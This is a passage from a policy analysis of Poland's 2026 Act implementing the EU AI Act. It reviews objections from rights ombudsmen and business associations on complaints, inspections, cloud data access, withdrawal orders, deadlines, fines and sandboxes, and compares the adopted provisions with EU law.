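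If every complainant were a party, each could inspect the file and appeal. A popular app could attract thousands of complaints, and the AI Commission would then struggle to finish within six months or to protect trade secrets. Polish competition law defines parties in almost the same way as the Act, but it also requires the competition office to give anyone who reports a practice a written answer with reasons. The Ombudsman's argument for telling people what happened to their complaint is therefore much stronger than his argument for giving them full party status.

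Complaints began to arrive in September but could not lead to an inspection until 28 October, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś rusza nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* (2026). Nasz Dziennik's *Od środy można składać skargi na działanie systemów AI* (2026) gives a wrong decision by an AI system as an example of grounds for a complaint. Many such complaints will probably fail before December 2027, because a wrong decision is not in itself a breach of the EU AI Act and the accuracy requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems do not apply until then.

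### Children, women and employees

The Children's Ombudsman, Monika Horna-Cieślak (2025), objected to the settlement procedure, which lets a firm avoid a fine altogether in exceptional circumstances. Article 71 of the June 2026 text rules out a settlement if the firm's conduct led to death or serious harm to health, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes all of these, as well as breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, which the Polish text leaves out.

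Horna-Cieślak asked the Ministry to add such breaches, particularly where they affect children. By her account, the Ministry replied that only the most serious consequences should rule out a settlement and that the AI Commission would assess each case. She answered that harm to children often builds up slowly, for example through discrimination or unequal access to public services, and that lenient settlements would weaken deterrence.

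The Ministry had a reason not to exclude every breach of fundamental rights from settlement. Most banned practices affect such rights, so a full exclusion would have let few of the AI Commission's early cases be settled. An exclusion limited to breaches affecting children would not have had that effect. The law now rules out a settlement where there is serious damage to property but allows one where children have been discriminated against.

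She also asked for a young person to sit on the Social Council. The June 2025 draft let her nominate a candidate, but she expected that candidate to be an adult from her office. She argued that the EU Charter gives children the right to be heard directly, and she proposed a seat for a member of a local youth council or a young person of her choice. As a precedent, she cited an existing national council that includes members of youth councils. The June 2026 text reserves no such seat, but it also sets no minimum age. She could therefore nominate a young person with experience in AI, though the AI Commission would not have to choose them.

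Commenters on women's rights and labour also raised objections during the consultation. The Ministry answered that the bill covered only the duties that would apply at that stage. The duties for high-risk AI, which includes systems used to select job applicants or assess employees, do not apply until December 2027. This delays protection in some of the cases that matter most to these commenters, who will have to rely mainly on the bans on certain uses of AI until then. Krzypkowska said at her hearing that the first inspection plan would cover systems that assess emotions at work and apps that "undress" people in photographs.

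## Does the Act burden business more than EU law requires?

Business associations said successive drafts of the bill were "gold-plated", meaning that they added national burdens to those EU law already imposes. The main duties and the maximum fines come from the EU AI Act, and the harshest Polish additions were removed before the Act passed. The remaining additions are mostly procedural: several short deadlines, minor criminal penalties and a rule that makes fines close to automatic.

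### Inspections beyond banned and high-risk systems

PIIT, Poland's chamber of IT and telecommunications companies, responded to the February 2025 draft in *Stanowisko do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2025). The chamber wanted inspections to focus on banned and high-risk systems, and existing regulators, such as the telecommunications office, to deal with other harm to users. It also wanted the AI Commission to open proceedings only over serious breaches, because cases about minor ones could paralyse firms.

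The Act that the Sejm adopted has no such limit. Article 48 lets the AI Commission inspect compliance with the whole EU AI Act. Most of this breadth comes from EU law. For example, a national authority has to enforce the transparency rules that apply to a shop's chatbot, even though the chatbot is neither banned nor high-risk. PIIT's limit would also have left the AI Commission with little beyond banned practices to inspect before December 2027.

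In some respects the Polish inspection rules are milder than EU law. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, also applies to AI systems and lets authorities inspect premises without notice, whereas the Act reserves such visits for exceptional cases. The February draft also allowed unannounced visits because of how a system was built or worked. PIIT objected that a system's design might justify a visit but not a surprise one, and the Act now requires a reasonable suspicion or a significant likelihood of harm. Where the Act has no rule of its own, the ordinary law on business inspections applies, including its annual limits on how long an authority may inspect a firm.

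### Access to data in the cloud

Article 42 of the February 2025 draft let inspectors demand access to computer systems and cloud storage that belonged to someone other than the inspected firm. The data they sought had to belong to the inspected firm, relate to the inspection and be accessible to the firm itself.

IAB Polska, the internet advertising association, objected in its *Uwagi do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* that inspectors could use the clause to read what a cloud company's clients stored in their accounts. It argued that a cloud company can't see that content, so it can't judge what is relevant to an inspection. Business clients also store data about their own customers, who have nothing to do with the case. IAB Polska wanted the clause deleted and wanted inspectors to go to the client instead. It cited Article 78(2) of the EU AI Act, which lets authorities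 request only data that are strictly necessary for their work.

By September 2025 the clause had moved to Article 36 but still covered another company's cloud. Konfederacja Lewiatan, one of Poland's main employers' organisations, criticised it in *Stanowisko Konfederacji Lewiatan do Projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2025). Lewiatan accepted that inspectors sometimes need more than documents, but warned that they could obtain trade secrets and personal data unrelated to the case, and that the state could then face claims for damages. It asked for a reference to the GDPR and Article 78(2).

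Konfederacja Lewiatan went further in its proposed amendments to the bill in the Sejm, *Propozycje poprawek Konfederacji Lewiatan do Projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026). These would have let an inspected firm decide what its inspectors could see, because the AI Commission would have had to skip any part of an inspection that the firm said would breach data protection or secrecy rules.

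The clause survived. Article 52 of the published Act has the same three limits and a slightly longer list of systems.

The objection is only partly convincing. Suppose a call centre stores its recordings in a rented cloud. Inspectors examining the call centre can ask it to open the recordings, and the cloud company does not have to hand over anything. If they are examining the cloud company instead, this clause does not entitle them to the call centre's recordings, because these are neither the cloud company's data nor stored on another firm's system. But the recordings contain customers' voices, so the concern about people outside the case is justified.

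Poland chose to mention the cloud explicitly, but Regulation 2019/1020 already lets authorities demand relevant data wherever a firm stores them. Article 78(2) also applies directly, so the reference to it that Konfederacja Lewiatan wanted would mainly have reminded inspectors of an existing limit. The confederation argued elsewhere in the same document that Polish law should not repeat EU regulations.

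### General-purpose models and foreign companies

Article 3(2) of the published Act extends its rules on AI systems to general-purpose models unless the Act provides otherwise. Konfederacja Lewiatan objected that Article 88 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on these models, which it exercises through its AI Office. A Polish authority that relied on Article 3(2) could come into conflict with that office. The confederation asked the Sejm to delete the provision or limit it to what the EU AI Act allows. IAB Polska had made a similar request a year earlier.

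The Sejm did neither. The practical risk is small, because a Polish statute cannot take away a power that EU law reserves for the European Commission, and Article 1 of the Act limits supervision of models to the scope of the EU AI Act. If a Polish company trains a general-purpose model and another company builds a chatbot on it, the AI Office supervises the model and the AI Commission normally supervises the chatbot. Still, Article 3(2) is misleading when read alone, and one more sentence would have prevented that.

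IAB Polska also wanted the Act to apply only to companies based in Poland. Poland could not have exempted foreign suppliers, because the EU AI Act itself covers companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based.

### Orders to withdraw a system

PIIT described Article 55(2) of the February 2025 draft as the most controversial and potentially most harmful provision in the bill. It let the AI Commission order a system off the market on grounds that included the system's influence on public opinion and mood, with a special rule for the 30 days before an election. The order could take effect immediately, so a company might not get a court ruling before the vote. PIIT feared political misuse and pointed out that no comparable rule applied to the media.

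An earlier draft went further than EU law requires by letting an authority withdraw AI systems on grounds relating to emotions and elections. The EU AI Act classifies systems intended to influence voters as high-risk, but it does not let an authority withdraw a system because of the public mood. The Ministry had removed these grounds by September 2025, which Konfederacja Lewiatan called a very good change.

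The confederation still wanted the whole provision deleted, because EU law already lets authorities have dangerous systems withdrawn. It also noted that the Polish version changed the order of the steps. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, the authority first tells the company to correct the problem or withdraw the system, and imposes its own measures if the company fails to act. The fast procedure in Article 63 of the published Act, which is partly a Polish addition, lets the AI Commission order withdrawal straight away.

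Business had more success in opposing the warning procedure. Under the February draft, the AI Commission could warn a company on a reasonable suspicion and then block its system or impose a fine if it did not comply. PIIT and the confederation argued that a company could lose its product without proof of a breach. The fine was dropped first, and the power to block was removed after the bill reached the Sejm. The AI Commission can now order a company that ignores a warning to inform the people affected, notify other authorities and publish the fact that the company did not comply. The Commission has to issue a formal decision to force the system off the market.

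### Deadlines and a separate procedure

The associations said that companies could not test software changes, check their security and obtain internal approval within the planned deadlines. IAB Polska usually asked for 60 days, while PIIT mostly asked for 14 or 30.

| Step | February 2025 draft | What business asked for | Published Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting to an inspection report | 7 days | 14 to 60 days | 14 days |
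| Reporting what was done after a warning | 14 days | 30 to 60 days | 21 days |
| Removing the effects of a breach | 14 days | 30 to 60 days | 14 days |
| Supplying the data used to calculate a fine | 14 days | 30 to 60 days | 14 days |
| Challenging an order in court | 1 week | 1 month | 1 week |

Poland chose most of these deadlines itself, but EU law would not have allowed 60 days in every case. Where a system poses a risk, Article 79 of the EU AI Act gives the company at most 15 working days to correct it, about the same as the 21 days that now apply after a warning.

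Konfederacja Lewiatan wanted a month to challenge orders, mainly because at the time an order could block a whole system. The Sejm has since removed that possibility, so the one-week deadline is easier to defend. The 14-day deadline for removing the effects of a breach is harder to justify, because a company gets at least 30 days to follow the milder recommendations issued after an inspection.

PIIT complained more broadly that Poland creates a new procedure for almost every EU law it implements, so companies and officials have to learn different deadlines and appeals. It wanted the code of administrative procedure to be the starting point, but the Act uses the code only to fill gaps. A company has a month to appeal against a decision under the Act. The appeal follows an existing route, since appeals against decisions of the competition, energy, telecommunications and rail regulators go to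 the same Warsaw court and cost the same 1,000 złoty.

The February draft also required companies to report serious incidents within 24 hours, although the EU AI Act generally allows up to 15 days. IAB Polska cited the EU limit but asked only for the Polish deadline to be extended to 72 hours, while PIIT wanted it deleted. Konfederacja Lewiatan later objected that the September draft gave companies that only use high-risk systems the same reporting duty as their suppliers. The published Act has no chapter on incidents, so only the EU rules apply.

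### Fines and criminal penalties

IAB Polska did not dispute the level of the fines, because they come directly from the EU AI Act. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the EU AI Act sets the maximum fine at the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover. A firm with an annual turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000 (7% of turnover) for a banned practice, rather than €35 million.

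The rule on when to impose a fine is a more serious Polish addition. PIIT objected that the February draft required the AI Commission to impose fines instead of allowing it to, whereas Article 99(7) of the EU AI Act leaves room to decide whether a fine is appropriate. Article 104 of the published Act keeps the mandatory wording. Article 110 also excludes a provision of the administrative code under which an authority issues only a caution if a breach is negligible and has ended.

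For example, a small shop might forget for two days to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot. A caution could be enough under the ordinary code. But once the AI Commission has found a breach of the Act in formal proceedings, the shop's clearest way to avoid a fine is a settlement, which can waive the fine only in exceptional mitigating circumstances. The shop could argue that Article 99(7) still gives the AI Commission a choice, but a court might have to confirm this.

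Under Article 107, the AI Commission may also cut a fine by 10 to 50 per cent if the company carries out the steps set out in an earlier warning within three months of receiving the fine, and if the breach did not cause death or serious harm to health. Konfederacja Lewiatan wanted a reduction of up to 90 per cent or a full waiver, arguing that a company that must still pay half has less reason to invest quickly in repairs.

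The proposed 90 per cent reduction for companies that comply only after the decision would have weakened the incentive to cooperate earlier. On a fine of 1 million złoty, such a company now pays at least 500,000. An ordinary settlement can bring the fine down to 300,000, and a company that reports itself before a case begins may pay as little as 100,000. Under the proposal, a company could have waited for the fine and still paid only 100,000.

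Two other changes favoured business. The February draft would have let the AI Commission's office keep the money from fines, which PIIT and IAB Polska saw as an incentive to impose more of them. Under Article 106 of the published Act, the money goes to the state budget. Under the February draft, people who obstructed an inspection could also have faced up to two years in prison. The Act replaced this with a fine or restriction of liberty, which usually means unpaid community work.

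The criminal penalties for obstruction are Poland's choice, as the EU AI Act does not require them. PIIT had asked for fines only and wrongly claimed that Polish data protection law went no further, when obstructing a UODO inspection can lead to up to two years in prison.

### Opinions, sandboxes and support for innovation

Businesses welcomed the individual opinions, which EU law does not require. Konfederacja Lewiatan particularly valued the protection for companies that follow these opinions. It also praised the publication of the opinions and of notices about legal changes that affect them.

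Each application for an opinion may cover only one issue, and a company must wait 30 days before it submits another. A company with five questions about a product needs about four months to ask them all. PIIT also pointed out that a company might not know whether the normal 30-day deadline or the longer 60-day one applied. The Act now requires the AI Commission to tell the company if it considers a case especially complicated, but sets no deadline for doing so. A company that hears nothing for 30 days still can't be sure that its own legal assessment has become the official opinion.

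IAB Polska worried that national authorities would interpret the EU AI Act in different ways. Article 8 of the Polish Act requires the AI Commission to take account of recommendations from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states. But the AI Commission's opinions do not bind authorities in other countries, so they only partly protect a Polish company that also sells its product in Germany.

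Free access to the regulatory sandbox for small and medium-sized firms is mainly an EU requirement, but Poland added the cap on what larger companies pay. Local governments pay at most twice the minimum monthly wage. Companies with no office or branch in the EU get a place only if any are left.

PIIT thought the bill offered so little support for innovation that it should be called an act on supervising the AI market. The published Act allows but does not require the minister to finance research and AI projects. Its annual limits on state spending total about 248 million złoty for 2026 to 2035. If costs are at risk of exceeding a year's limit, the AI Commission's chair must cut spending on the Act's tasks, which could affect both supervision and services for companies. IAB Polska had asked for a larger budget for the Commission because it doubted the planned funds would cover both.

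### The last twenty amendments

Konfederacja Lewiatan sent the Speaker of the Sejm a twenty-point set of proposals on 23 April 2026. The published Act meets seven of the points in full, two in part and eleven not at all.

| Result | Main points |
|---|---|
| Met | The AI Commission may consult companies about trade secrets before it publishes opinions or decisions; surprise inspections need a reasonable suspicion or a significant likelihood of harm; missing a deadline after an inspection no longer leads automatically to proceedings |
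| Partly met | More time to respond to a warning, and no blocking order if a company ignores it; a clearer limit on how inspectors may look at legal correspondence |
| Not met | General-purpose models; cloud access; larger reductions in fines; a month to challenge orders; removal of the company's burden of proving that documents are legally privileged |

The Sejm mostly accepted corrections and safeguards that did not stop the AI Commission from doing its work. The main exception was the removal of blocking orders after a warning, which took a real power away from the Commission.

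### Where business and rights bodies agreed

Like the Ombudsman, PIIT wanted the AI Commission to tell complainants how it had dealt with their complaints, arguing that people who receive an answer are less likely to submit the same complaint again. PIIT also wanted an open competition for the chair, which an earlier draft had included, and seats on the AI Commission for academics and civil society. None of these requests succeeded. PIIT and IAB Polska also asked that a court or prosecutor approve any transfer of sensitive information to the police, but the Act does not require this.

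The two sides disagreed about when the AI Commission should have to open proceedings. Article 58 of the published Act requires it to do so if a complaint leads it to conclude that a breach may have occurred. Konfederacja Lewiatan wanted to leave the decision to the Commission, so that it could first weigh the seriousness of the matter and the credibility of the complaint. Article 85 of the EU AI Act does not require proceedings in every such case, so the confederation was right that Poland had gone further than EU law requires. But this duty is one of the few protections that complainants have.

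PIIT and IAB Polska also opposed the Social Council's power to request proceedings against individual companies, because its members might work for competitors or lack the expertise to judge a case. The February draft had also let the Council request inspections. The Act removed that power but kept the right to request proceedings, which gives the Council's civil society members a way of bringing cases that ordinary complainants don't have.
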